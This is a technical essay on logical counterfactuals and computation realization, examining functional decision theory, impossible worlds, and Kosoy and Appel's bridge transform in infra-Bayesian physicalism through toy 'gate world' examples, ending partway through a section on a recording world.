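Functional decision theory, proposed by Yudkowsky and Soares, treats the output of a computation as a variable that we can intervene on, as did its forerunner, timeless decision theory. Altair (2013) explains in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* that timeless decision theory starts from a graph in which arrows show how variables depend on one another. It adds a node for the agent's algorithm above the node for the agent's action, and draws further arrows to any other node that represents the same algorithm. We then set the algorithm's node to a value and follow the arrows.

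Yudkowsky and Soares first consider an operator that would take any logical sentence and work out what the world would be like if it were true, but they admit that it isn't clear how to define one. Instead, they assume that the agent already has a graph G that shows how logical facts affect everything else. For each action a, the agent sets the variable "output of my decision function" to a and calculates the expected payoff. It then takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

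In Newcomb's problem, one box contains $1,000 and a second box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put the million in the second box if and only if she expected the agent to leave the first box behind. If we intervene on the agent's physical action, the contents of the boxes stay the same, so taking both is always worth $1,000 more. If we intervene on the output of the decision function, the prediction changes too, because the graph has an arrow from the function to the prediction. Taking only the second box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

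For the gate world, we add a node for AND(1,1) with an arrow to c at each step after the start. Setting this node to 0 makes c equal to 0 at all those steps, while a and b stay at 1. The state remains (1,1,0) forever, the same history we get by holding c at 0. Most people would probably give this answer. It involves no contradiction because the calculation never uses the fact that AND(1,1) is 1. The intervention replaces that value before anything else can depend on it.

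But we chose where to put the arrow. Without an arrow from AND(1,1) to c, c would stay at 1. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048 to explain what the arrows should represent. The calculators' displays depend on the same sum, even if they are on opposite sides of the universe and have no common cause. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and if one were green instead, the other would still be pink. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two physical systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it.

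People can discover ordinary causal arrows by experiment, and Judea Pearl and others have developed a detailed theory of how to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no comparable theory exists for arrows from logical facts, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), functional decision theory would need something like a formal account of logical causality.

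Soares and Fallenstein explain that it would be hard to build the graph from a detailed model of the world because such a model consists of molecules, not algorithms. Someone has to recognise that two collections of molecules run the same algorithm, even if one runs it in an unfamiliar programming language or in a deliberately obscure form. Finding all the exact copies would not be enough. An opponent who copies the agent's choice 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise also depends on the agent's algorithm, as do people who predict the agent from a rough idea of how it thinks.

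Yudkowsky and Soares also describe these imagined scenarios as notes on scratch paper, which help an agent decide and need not correspond to any world outside its head. That may be enough for a theory of choice. But counterfactual support is supposed to be a property of the world, and an agent's notes can't give the gate world this property unless something makes the arrows in those notes correct.

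### Impossible worlds

Philosophers have mostly approached the same problem through the meaning of "if". Lewis's account evaluates a counterfactual by considering the closest possible worlds in which its supposition is true, but there is no possible world in which AND(1,1) is 0. Lewis counted all counterfactuals of this sort as true, so on his account "if AND(1,1) were 0, c would be 0" and "if AND(1,1) were 0, c would be 1" are both true.

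Daniel Nolan defended an alternative in *Impossible Worlds* (1997). One of his examples is that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America at the time would not have cared. This seems true, and the claim that they would have cared seems false, even though squaring the circle with a ruler and compass is impossible. Nolan therefore adds impossible worlds to the possible ones. On his account, the statement about Hobbes is true if the children don't care in the closest impossible worlds where he succeeds.

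In the gate world, this gives c = 0 if c still equals AND(1,1) in the closest world where AND(1,1) = 0. But in another impossible world, AND(1,1) is 0, the rule sets c to AND(1,1), and c is 1 anyway. Impossible worlds can be like this because they don't have to contain everything that follows logically from what is true in them. This one matches the actual history in every cell, so to get c = 0, we have to count it as less close than a world where c changes to follow the rule. Lewis had to rank small miracles against differences in history, and we need a similar ranking for violations of logic.

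Timothy Williamson defends the view that all counterfactuals with impossible suppositions are true. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that some seem false only until we examine them more closely. For example, if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and so on down to 0 being 1. Under that supposition, someone who gave no right answers would have given one. For AND(1,1), the same argument takes only one step. Its value is 1, so supposing that it is 0 makes 1 equal to 0, and the two possible answers about c no longer differ.

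A defender of impossible worlds can reply that the closest ones don't include all these consequences. People seem to reason this way about an unproved conjecture when they suppose it false and follow only some of the implications. Yudkowsky and Soares take this ability as evidence that the difficulty is technical and not philosophical. But mathematicians who do this usually don't know that the supposition is false, whereas everyone knows what AND(1,1) is. Someone who uses impossible worlds in this case has to assume a ranking of worlds that already determines which consequences to follow.

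### Altering one mathematical fact

*How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley, 2017) addresses this question more directly, with a method for cases where a mathematical fact helps to explain a physical one. For example, some North American cicadas emerge every 13 years, and one explanation is that a prime-numbered cycle coincides less often with the shorter cycles of predators. If this explanation is right, it should make sense to say that the cicadas would have had a different cycle if 13 had not been prime.

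Baron, Colyvan and Ripley work out what would have happened by altering the mathematical fact and limiting how far the change spreads. For example, we can suppose that 13 had 2 and 6 as factors. If 2 × 6 were both 12 and 13, these two numbers would be equal and the rest of arithmetic would soon collapse. So we let 2 × 6 equal 13 instead of 12, and leave as much of the rest of arithmetic as possible unchanged. They then follow the change to the physical facts, using structural equations that connect these facts to the altered mathematics.

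If we suppose that two times six had a different output, we have to choose which other facts of arithmetic to hold fixed. Two times six is also six plus six, so if addition stays the same, multiplying by two can no longer be the same as adding a number to itself. If we keep this connection, six plus six has to change too, and so do many other sums.

We can do the same with the gate world by changing one entry in the table for AND, so that AND(1,1) is 0. The altered function gives 0 for every input. If the rule sets c to "a AND b" and we leave the rule unchanged, c becomes 0.

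But the gate world's rule could also be written as "a times b", which gives the same results. If only AND changes, 1 × 1 is still 1, so c stays at 1 in the version that multiplies. To make c equal to 0 there as well, multiplication must change too. The change might also spread to other logical operations. "a AND b" is equivalent to "NOT (NOT a OR NOT b)", so keeping this equivalence when AND(1,1) is 0 requires changing either NOT or OR. If we keep NOT, then 0 OR 0 has to be 1, and any part of the world that computes 0 OR 0 will change too.

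This method makes it clear that someone has to choose where the change stops, which the other approaches tend to leave implicit. If the limit is narrow, the answer depends on which of several equivalent texts the world program uses, and if it is wider, the answer depends on which equivalences we decide to keep. The method also needs a connection between the altered fact and the physical world. For the cicadas, a biological theory about predators provides this connection. A complete world program has no separate theory of this kind, so the connection has to come from the program's rule or from us.

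### Where the arrow comes from

None of these methods derives from the world program alone which physical variables depend on a given computation. Functional decision theory requires an arrow from AND(1,1) to c, Nolan's account requires a ranking that keeps c tied to the conjunction, and Baron, Colyvan and Ripley's account requires a structural equation connecting c to the conjunction. Given any of these, c = 0 follows almost immediately. The material conditional and the proof-based method need no such connection, but they imply every other value of c as well as 0. An inductor that is still uncertain may have learned a connection, but it can lose that connection once it is no longer uncertain.

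The word "AND" in the gate world's rule is weak grounds for drawing an arrow, because a rule can compute a conjunction without naming it, for example by looking up the answer in a list, and constant folding removes the word without changing the history. Anyone who wants an arrow in the gate world and none in the playback world must therefore rely on the program's text, or on interventions that show how c responds to a and b.

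This gap is easy to overlook because the person who poses the question usually fills it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that in the five-and-ten problem, we can easily tell from the outside what would happen if the agent took the ten, because we can imagine putting a different agent into the same problem. But to imagine this, we must already have divided the universe into an agent and everything else, which is most of the difficulty. Likewise, when we ask what c would be if AND(1,1) were 0, we have already picked out part of the gate world as the place where the conjunction happens.

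Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from a function to a physical system when the system computes that function. Using these arrows to decide what a world computes is nearly circular, because drawing them requires already knowing which functions its systems compute, and Chalmers's answer to that question relied on counterfactuals. To avoid this circularity, we need to derive the arrows from beliefs about computations and physics that don't already include them, which Kosoy's bridge transform attempts to do.

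## The bridge transform

Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021. The theory uses the bridge transform to determine which computations a world runs. A reasoner needs to know this when it searches the world for its own source code. In an AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Kosoy explained informally that a world runs a program, roughly, if a different output from the program would make the world look different.

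In the gate world, c takes the output of AND(1,1), so c would stay at 0 if that output were 0. In the playback world, c becomes 1 whatever the output is. The bridge transform turns this comparison into a calculation.

### A joint belief about computations and physics

The theory starts with a finite set of programs and a finite set of possible outputs. A computational universe assigns one of these outputs to every program, whether or not the output is correct. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the set of all computational universes. If AND(1,1) is the only program, Γ has two members, universe 0 and universe 1, named after the output each assigns. Even programs that never halt get an output. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because nobody can have evidence about what such a program outputs.

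Universe 0 is wrong about AND(1,1), but it contains no contradiction, because it is only a list that pairs one program with one output. This avoids the problem that arose when we supposed that AND(1,1) was 0 and reasoned from the ordinary axioms of arithmetic.

The second ingredient is a set Φ of physical states. In this theory, a physical state usually describes a whole history rather than a single moment. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. For the toy worlds, we need only two physical states, "c stays at 0" and "c turns to 1".

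A hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about computational universes and physical states. For the gate world, Θ allows two pairs: universe 0 with "c stays at 0", and universe 1 with "c turns to 1". For the playback world, it pairs both universes with "c turns to 1".

Θ expresses Knightian uncertainty about these pairs by using a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For the gate world, the set contains every way of dividing the probability between the two allowed pairs, including putting all of it on universe 0. To evaluate a plan, the reasoner calculates the expected loss under each distribution in the set and uses the highest.

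Strictly speaking, the members of Θ are contributions. A contribution is like a probability distribution, except that its weights may add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel need contributions because some of their operations reduce the total weight. Θ must also be convex and closed, and if it contains a contribution, it must contain every smaller one.

### The definition

The bridge transform adds a third item to each pair, producing a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe, x is a physical state, and α is a set of computational universes. We can think of α as the universes that the physical facts leave open. The world realizes a program's computation if and only if every universe in α gives the program the same output.

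Let elΓ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. Kosoy and Appel's Definition 1.1 states that a contribution θ over triples belongs to Br(Θ), the bridge transform of Θ, exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Consistency: supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ.
- Exchange: pr(χ · (s × id)∗θ) ∈ Θ for every function s from Γ to Γ.

The consistency condition requires y to belong to α in every triple in supp θ, the set of triples to which θ gives some weight. Otherwise, the physical facts would rule out the correct computational universe.

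The exchange condition describes a procedure:

1. Choose any function s that turns computational universes into computational universes.
2. Move the weight on each triple (y, α, x) to (s(y), α, x). This changes the computational universe but leaves α and x alone.
3. Delete the weight on any triple whose new universe is not in α. The symbol χ stands for this step.
4. Drop α, and add up the weights for each remaining pair of a computational universe and a physical state. The symbol pr stands for this step.
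5. Check that the result is a contribution in Θ.

In other words, if physics leaves every universe in α open, the hypothesis must still allow the result when we replace the correct universe with any other in α. In the simplest case, θ puts all its weight on one triple (y, α, x), and the condition holds if Θ allows x together with every universe in α.

Kosoy and Appel justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties. For example, if we apply the bridge transform and then forget α, we get Θ back. But *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which applies the theory to an agent in a quantum environment, doubts that allowing every function s is fully principled. A computational universe is a table of outputs, and most functions from Γ to Γ scramble the whole table. The article's results mainly depend on having functions that can take any universe to any other,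 so they might still hold for a different choice of functions.

### One program

In the gate world, suppose c turns to 1 and α contains both universes. Replacing universe 1 with universe 0 gives the pair "universe 0, c turns to 1", which the hypothesis excludes. So α can only be {1}, and the gate world realizes AND(1,1).

In the playback world, the same exchange gives an allowed pair, so α can be {0, 1}. All the weight can go on triples in which the physical facts are compatible with either output, so the highest probability that the playback world does not realize AND(1,1) is 1.

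The theory also covers worlds with chance. Suppose a gate makes an error with probability 0.1, in which case c takes the wrong value and keeps it. Then c turns to 1 with probability 0.9 if AND(1,1) is 1, and with probability 0.1 if AND(1,1) is 0.

The total weight on triples with α = {0, 1} can be at most 0.2. This is because the weight on "c stays at 0" can be at most 0.1 after an exchange that sends everything to universe 1, and the weight on "c turns to 1" can be at most 0.1 after an exchange that sends everything to universe 0.

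Kosoy and Appel prove a general formula for one program with two possible outputs. The highest probability that the world does not realize the program is 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical states. d is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the unreliable gate, d = (|0.9 − 0.1| + |0.1 − 0.9|)/2 = 0.8.

The number 0.2 can be interpreted as the probability that the gate tosses a fair coin instead of computing the conjunction. The coin gives the right answer half the time, so such a gate is right with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 and behaves exactly like one that errs 10 percent of the time.

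| World | Chance that c turns to 1 if AND(1,1) is 0 | Chance that c turns to 1 if AND(1,1) is 1 | Highest probability of not realizing AND(1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate world | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gate that errs 10% of the time | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gate that errs 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gate that always errs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wire world | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Playback world | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The gate that always errs realizes AND(1,1) as surely as the gate world does, because anyone who knows about the fault can infer the correct output from c. The wire world gets the same result as the playback world, because c copies a, and a is 1 whatever the value of AND(1,1).

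### All four inputs

Now suppose Γ covers the four programs AND(0,0), AND(0,1), AND(1,0) and AND(1,1). The computational universes are the sixteen ways of filling in the truth table. In the gate world, c turns to 1 in the eight universes where AND(1,1) is 1 and stays at 0 in the other eight.

When c turns to 1, the largest possible α is the set of eight universes where AND(1,1) is 1. Adding any other universe would violate the exchange condition. The output of each of the other three programs varies across these eight universes, so the gate world definitely realizes AND(1,1) and need not realize anything else. In the playback world, α can contain all sixteen universes.

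The three rows that the history left empty therefore remain empty, so under the bridge transform the gate world computes only one value of AND, not the whole function.

If another gate in the same world received the inputs 1 and 0, it would fix another row, and the largest α would shrink to four universes. If two more gates received the remaining inputs, it would shrink to one. A second gate with the inputs 1 and 1 would change nothing, because α depends on whether physics fixes an output, not on how often. Kosoy regards this as an advantage because she sees no clear answer to how many copies of a program a computer runs if it calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or has thicker wires than usual.

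Physics can also fix a relation between outputs without fixing the outputs. Suppose a world has one cell, which is 1 if AND(1,0) and AND(1,1) have different outputs and 0 otherwise. If the cell is 1, α can contain all eight universes in which the outputs differ. The world then need not realize either computation, although its physical state carries some information about both. Kosoy and Appel call this kind of connection entanglement, but they are not referring to quantum mechanics.

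### Why the output has to be open

These results depend on Θ leaving the output of AND(1,1) open. If we build the correct answer into the hypothesis for the playback world, the only allowed pair is "universe 1, c turns to 1". Then α cannot be {0, 1}, because replacing universe 1 with universe 0 gives an excluded pair. The playback world therefore realizes AND(1,1), even though its rule sets c to 1 without computing anything.

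Ordinary probabilities do not solve the problem. Suppose the reasoner gives universes 1 and 0 probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. If we move all the weight with α = {0, 1} to universe 0, the result can be in Θ only if that weight is at most 0.1. So the highest probability that the playback world does not realize AND(1,1) is 0.1, although c has nothing to do with the output. For a program with a million equally likely outputs, it would be one in a million.

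Kosoy concludes that with a single probability distribution, more or less every program counts as running. Knightian uncertainty avoids this because Θ includes distributions that put all probability on universe 0 and distributions that put all probability on universe 1. The exchange condition can then test whether physics depends on the output without also testing how likely the reasoner considers each output.

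Averaging hypotheses before transforming them can cause the opposite error. Suppose a reasoner gives equal weight to the gate world and to the gate that always errs. Both realize AND(1,1). But if we average them first, c turns to 1 with probability one half whichever output is correct, so the transform of the average allows AND(1,1) to be unrealized with probability 1. Kosoy and Appel therefore transform each hypothesis separately, drop its physical states, and then average the results. With this method, if a reasoner gives the gate world a weight of 8/9 and the playback world a weight of 1/9, the highest probability that AND(1,1) is unrealized is 1/9.

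Knightian uncertainty also provides a logical counterfactual. To suppose that AND(1,1) is 0, we keep only the contributions in Θ that give no weight to universe 1. In the gate world, all the remaining weight is on "c stays at 0", and in the playback world it is on "c turns to 1". If we had built the correct answer into Θ, only the contribution with no weight at all would remain. Its expected loss is zero, so if losses cannot be negative, no outcome could look better than the impossible output. An agent certain of its own action would then choose by comparing that action with alternatives that all had zero expected loss.

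### Counterfactuals about policies

A reasoner can apply this to its own source code, G, which takes a history h of past actions and observations and returns the next action, G(h). For example, if a hypothesis implies that the world would look different depending on which hand G would return as the one to raise after the reasoner sees a red room, then the hypothesis predicts that the reasoner will see a red room.

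To choose a policy π, which specifies an action for every history, the reasoner has to suppose that G follows π. One way is to keep only the computational universes in which G(h) = π(h) for every h. Kosoy and Appel call this the naive counterfactual and object that it makes the reasoner responsible for copies of itself with false memories.

Suppose an agent starts by choosing left or right, then sees a light that is on or off, and then chooses again. Its code picks left at the start. Someone simulates it with a memory of having picked right and seen the light on. Under the naive counterfactual, the agent's policy for this history determines what the simulated copy does. An agent with this memory must then consider that it may be the copy, so it can't fully trust its memory or learn from it.

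Definition 1.5 gives the fair counterfactual, which only requires G to follow π when the history is genuine. Given a pair (y, α), a history h is genuine if it meets these requirements:

- At every earlier point in h, all the universes in α agree that G would have taken the action that h records.
- Some complete course of events contains h and is consistent with y. This means that any results the agent has seen on its computer are the outputs that y assigns to those programs.

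The fair counterfactual for a policy π keeps the pairs (y, α) in which G(h) = π(h) for every genuine h. For each policy, the reasoner removes the contributions that give weight to any other pair and calculates the highest expected loss among the remaining contributions. It then picks the policy with the lowest result.

In the example, it isn't true in every universe in α that G would have picked right at the start, so the false history isn't genuine. The agent treats whatever the simulated copy does next as outside its control. But if the agent loses consciousness and then continues from the same sequence of actions and observations, its history is still genuine. Kosoy explained to Filan that this continuity is logical rather than physical.

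Kosoy and Appel describe this definition as tentative. They support it with a single result, that the fair counterfactual depends only on what π does after histories π could have produced. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the naive version because it is simpler, and states that its theorems hold for both versions.

### Why the answer is never a definite no

For the playback world, the highest probabilities of realizing and of not realizing AND(1,1) are both 1, because the bridge transform includes triples with α = {1} and with α = {0, 1}. In general, if it allows some α, it also allows any subset of α that still contains the correct universe. The bridge transform can therefore show that a world certainly runs a program, but never that it certainly does not.

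In the quantum setting, the highest probability that the agent exists with a given history is therefore always 1, which is uninformative, so *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* studies the highest probability that the agent does not exist with that history. The table above gives the corresponding probability for AND(1,1).

Kosoy accepts this because any description of the world may leave something out. Suppose the playback world has a fourth cell, d, which stores the output of AND(1,1) and never affects a, b or c. A reasoner who describes the world only in terms of a, b and c finds no trace of the computation, but adding d to the description shows that the world does realize it. Kosoy and Appel want a more detailed description to narrow down the earlier answer without contradicting it, so the earlier answer has to allow for computations that the reasoner hasn't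 noticed yet.

This restricts what the reasoner can care about. Suppose it loses 10 points if the world does not realize AND(1,1) and nothing otherwise. Its highest expected loss is 0 in the gate world, 2 with the gate that errs 10 percent of the time, and 10 in the playback world. If it instead loses 10 points when the world realizes AND(1,1), its highest expected loss is 10 in all three, because in the worst case the computation is running. No evidence or action could reduce that loss, so there is no point in wanting the computation not to run.

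The resulting restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, is that a loss function must never decrease when α grows. Any other loss function gives the same results as one that satisfies the principle, because the reasoner always considers the worst case among the smaller sets.

The principle has unattractive consequences. The reasoner can never regard a computation as bad in itself, so it cannot prefer that a program simulating someone's misery not run. The destruction of everything it cares about is always the worst outcome, and creating another, separate world can never make things worse. If the reasoner cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never harmful.

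Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. People can easily imagine a world that is worse than nothing. She and Appel suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the theory, or that we may have to accept the consequences. They also considered that an agent can never be certain what death is like, so preferring death to some other outcome might reflect doubt that death is the end.

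### Ogren's conservative transform

Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version without this restriction, using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. Ogren calls the original the liberal bridge transform and the new one the conservative bridge transform. The conservative version takes the liberal one's result and keeps only the contributions whose sets α are as large as possible. It then adds whatever the exchange operations produce from these, along with all their mixtures and all smaller contributions.

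For the playback world, only α = {0, 1} is left, so the world definitely does not realize AND(1,1). The result for the gate world does not change. For the gate that errs 10 percent of the time, the probability of realizing AND(1,1) is now at most 0.8, which matches the limit of 0.2 on not realizing it. A loss function can now penalize a computation for running, because the reasoner can be sure that some computations are not running.

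The drawback of the conservative transform is that it lacks a property called refinement, as Ogren shows with a very small example. Under the liberal transform, if one hypothesis is a more specific version of another, its transform is also more specific, so a reasoner who learns more can rule out possibilities but never has to add any.

The example has two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. One hypothesis allows both universes, with complete uncertainty about which is correct. Its conservative transform gives α = {1, 2}, so there is definitely no connection between computations and physics. The other, more specific hypothesis allows only universe 1. Its conservative transform gives α = {1}, which the first transform excludes.

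This is our playback world with the universes renamed. Under the conservative transform, a reasoner who leaves AND(1,1) open is certain that the playback world does not realize it, but becomes certain of the opposite after adding the fact that AND(1,1) is 1. Under the liberal transform, the reasoner would go from unsure to certain, which is less of a problem.

The hidden cell d causes a similar reversal. With the conservative transform, the answer is a definite no when the description uses only a, b and c, and adding d changes it to a definite yes. Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets as an easy way to avoid monotonicity. They expected this to damage the reasoner's ability to learn, but did not prove it. Ogren regards the lack of a connection to learning theory as the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism, so it's unclear how much the loss of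 refinement matters.

The conservative version gives the expected answer for the playback world, but only at a given level of detail. Using it to show that a world does not run a program also requires a reason to think the description is complete. A complete world program could provide that reason, since it rules out hidden cells.

### Where the dependence comes from

In the toy-world calculations, we decided which pairs each hypothesis allows. We paired universe 0 with "c stays at 0" in the gate world and with "c turns to 1" in the playback world. These pairings contain the same information as an arrow from AND(1,1) to c, so the objection is that we put the answer in by hand.

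We could try to derive the pairs by running the world program once for each computational universe, replacing every call to AND with the output that universe assigns. This gives the right pairs for both worlds, but, like altering one entry in the table for AND, it fails if the gate world's rule is written as "a times b".

The theory can partly remedy this by including in Θ a relation between two computations while leaving both outputs open. Suppose Γ covers AND(1,1) and 1 × 1, and Θ excludes every universe in which they differ. If c equals 1 × 1 and turns to 1, the only universe left is one where both outputs are 1, so the world realizes both computations. Without the relation, it would only have to realize 1 × 1. With the relation, the choice between "AND" and "times" no longer matters, provided that someone has already decided which mathematical relations to include.

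Filan asked Kosoy how much work it takes to specify the connection between computations and physics. She replied that nobody has to specify it. The reasoner starts with a prior over hypotheses with different connections or none, and uses evidence to narrow them down. She suggested a prior that favours simple hypotheses, like the one in Solomonoff induction, although she and Appel had not worked out a specific version.

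On this reply, a reasoner could have beliefs about the connection without a designer writing them down, but evidence may not settle which beliefs are right. Any deterministic world program produces a history, and we can pair that same history with every computational universe. The resulting hypothesis contains no connection, even if the program's rule multiplies thousands of numbers. It makes the same predictions as a hypothesis in which each product comes from the computational universe, because the two differ only in universes where some output is wrong. The two may also be about equally short. The gate and playback worlds raised this problem for interventions, and here it arises in the choice of Θ.

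The reasoner's own source code is an exception for practical purposes. If a hypothesis contains no connection between G and physics, the reasoner's choice of policy makes no difference under it. The reasoner's decisions therefore depend on the hypotheses that do contain a connection, even if the evidence doesn't favour them. This gives the reasoner a reason to act as if the world runs its code, but no similar reason to believe that the world runs a conjunction.

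### Whether realization is objective

Kosoy and Appel themselves raise a related worry. If Θ contains a mathematical fact, that fact holds in every universe in α, whatever the physical state is. This happened when we built AND(1,1) = 1 into the hypothesis for the playback world. But Θ represents a particular reasoner's beliefs, so two reasoners who know different amounts of mathematics may disagree about which computations the same world realizes, even though neither seems to be mistaken.

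Kosoy and Appel reply that the reasoner is part of the world. If it has learned that AND(1,1) is 1, its memory depends on that fact, so the physical state does contain the information. A second reasoner who knows this should agree that the world realizes the computation. They conclude that realization may be objective in some sense after all, and suggest looking for theorems about when such reasoners must agree.

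The reply makes the disagreement less arbitrary, but it also changes the reason for the verdict. The world now realizes AND(1,1) because a reasoner somewhere in it has worked out the answer, not because of anything that happens to c. The bridge transform cannot distinguish these two cases, because α describes what the whole physical state leaves open and does not assign computations to parts of it. Our playback world has three cells and no reasoner. If someone outside it builds AND(1,1) = 1 into Θ, the transform still counts the computation as realized, even though no memory inside the world makes that verdict correct.

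A reasoner can avoid this error by keeping the output open in its hypotheses even after learning what it is. The theory allows this because the reasoner chooses its whole policy in advance from a fixed prior, instead of revising its hypotheses as it learns. The verdict then depends on which mathematical facts the prior leaves open. Kosoy and Appel give no rule for choosing these facts, and a prior that left too much open would lose relations such as the one between "AND" and "times".

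## Cases where the two kinds of counterfactual disagree

Intervening on a or b changes a gate's input but keeps its function, while a logical counterfactual keeps the input and changes the function's output. In the gate world, c would be 0 if b were 0, and also if AND(1,1) were 0. In the playback world, c would be 1 in both cases. The two kinds of counterfactual therefore give the same result in each of these worlds, but they don't always agree.

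The two kinds of counterfactual concern different rows of the table for c. Changing a and b gives the values in the three rows that don't occur in the history. Supposing that AND(1,1) is 0 concerns the row for a = 1 and b = 1, which does occur. The values in the other three rows don't determine where the 1 in this row comes from, so we can construct worlds that pass one test and fail the other.

The four worlds below are illustrations, not published test cases. All inputs stay at 1, and c starts at 0. To suppose that AND(1,1) is 0, we run the world program but make AND return 0 whenever both its inputs are 1.

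### A gate behind a guard

In the first world, the rule for c checks a and then b. If either is 0, the rule sets c to 1. Otherwise, it calls AND(a, b) and sets c to the result.

Whatever we do to a and b, c becomes 1, as in the playback world. But if AND(1,1) were 0, c would stay at 0, as in the gate world.

This depends on how the guard works. Suppose the rule called AND to check whether both inputs are 1. If AND(1,1) were 0, the guard would treat the inputs as if one of them were 0, and c would become 1 after all, because the change to AND would affect two calls and the effects would cancel out.

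Interventions inside the rule can also distinguish the guarded gate from the playback world. If the guarded gate's rule stores the result of the call in a temporary cell before copying it to c, overriding that cell with 0 makes c equal to 0, but the playback world has no such cell to override.

In ordinary usage, a conjunction gate gives 0 for the inputs 1 and 0. The device as a whole doesn't, so it seems right to conclude from interventions on a and b that it isn't a conjunction gate. Yet it would be odd to deny that the device computes AND(1,1), since it calls a working routine with those inputs. Under the bridge transform, a world can compute single rows of the table, so the device does count as computing AND(1,1).

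A similar example came up in a discussion of *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, where St Jules (2022) asked how neurons that stay inactive during an experience could matter to it. A commenter imagined someone who can predict a person's every action and surrounds her with hidden cameras that set off a bomb if she deviates from the prediction. She can no longer respond normally to different circumstances, although nobody has touched her. St Jules answered that her unmodified brain would still do what it should in some circumstances, whereas an ordinary unconscious object would do so only if we first turned it into a different system.

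The guarded gate also has this weaker ability, because removing the guard leaves a routine that gives the right answer for all four inputs. The playback world has no such routine to uncover. But if we cut the guarded gate's routine down to its entry for (1,1), removing the guard would no longer leave a conjunction gate, and the logical verdict would have little basis beyond the routine's name.

Derek Shiller raised a more extreme version in the same discussion, imagining a brain whose neurons pop into existence just in time to affect the next ones and then vanish. He did not share the intuition that removing idle parts this way would make no difference. St Jules thought the brain would still be conscious if the signals kept their causal influence. But St Jules also admitted to being inclined to treat unused parts as important in some systems and not in others, and said this "doesn't make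 much sense".

The guarded gate is easier to judge with a particular purpose in mind. To predict c after a change to b, we should use the intervention, which gives 1. But suppose we replace AND with an agent's decision procedure, which the world runs in one situation while using a default in all others. An agent in that situation needs to know what would follow from each answer it could give. We can show this by supposing a different output, but not by changing a or b, because the world then uses the default instead of running the agent's procedure.

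### A gate that picks the smaller value

In the second world, the rule compares a and b, then copies a to c if a is smaller and copies b to c otherwise. This gives the same result as AND in all four rows, so interventions on a and b cannot distinguish this world from the gate world.

If AND(1,1) were 0, c would still turn to 1, as it would in the version of the gate world that multiplies, unless finding the smaller of two bits counts as the same computation as taking their AND.

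An engineer would use this device as a conjunction gate, so interventions fit the ordinary notion here. It is less clear whether the device runs the same program as the gate world. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes situations in which people can reasonably disagree about whether two programs implement the same algorithm.

A later paper of the same name, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), explains why the two standard answers are unsatisfactory. Treating programs as equivalent if they compute the same function is too coarse, because a fast method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network would then be the same algorithm as an exhaustive search. Requiring their texts to be identical is too fine, because adding a comment would produce a new algorithm.

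Both answers also cause trouble for logical counterfactuals. If only programs with identical text count as the same, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma should ignore its twin once someone adds a comment to the twin's code. If computing the same function is enough, Chalmers's machine that always prints 0 is equivalent to his machine that tests for primes and then prints 0 anyway. But if the prime tester had printed 1 for 7, we would have little reason to think that the simpler machine would have printed 1 too.

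Requiring only the same output would be worse. AND(1,1), min(1,1) and the constant in the playback world all have the output 1. If that made them the same computation, every world in which c turns to 1 would depend on AND(1,1). To avoid this, we have to compare what the rules would give for other inputs, as we do with interventions. So although a logical counterfactual keeps the input fixed, we may have to vary the input to decide which other computations it should change.

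The range of inputs matters too. Multiplying two numbers and taking the smaller one give the same result when each number is 0 or 1, but for 2 and 3 they give 6 and 2. So whether they are the same computation can depend on inputs that the cells in our world can't hold.

Other proposals fall between the two extremes. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) defines an algorithm as a set of execution traces, which record the steps of a run. Under this definition, two differently written programs that return a Boolean value unchanged express the same algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) starts from the weaker hypothesis that there is a family of equivalence relations that each capture the intuitive notion of equivalence to some degree. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* calls the choice of relation "really a subjective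 decision" and allows different relations for different purposes.

If the choice depends on our purpose, so does whether c would be 0 in this world if AND(1,1) were 0. This matters less for a theory of choice than for an account of counterfactual support, because a decision-maker can allow for partial connections. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* lists as an open problem how to infer when parts of a causal graph represent "the same or similar types of calculations", and which conditional probabilities to assign to them. For example, an agent could expect a differently written twin to match its choice with a probability of 0.9 without deciding whether they run the same algorithm, though it would still need a reason for choosing 0.9.

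### A recording made by a gate

The third world has an extra cell, m, which starts at 0. In the first step, a gate stores AND(a, b) in m and then switches off permanently. At every step, c copies the previous value of m. So m is 1 from step 1 onwards, and c is 1 from step 2 onwards.

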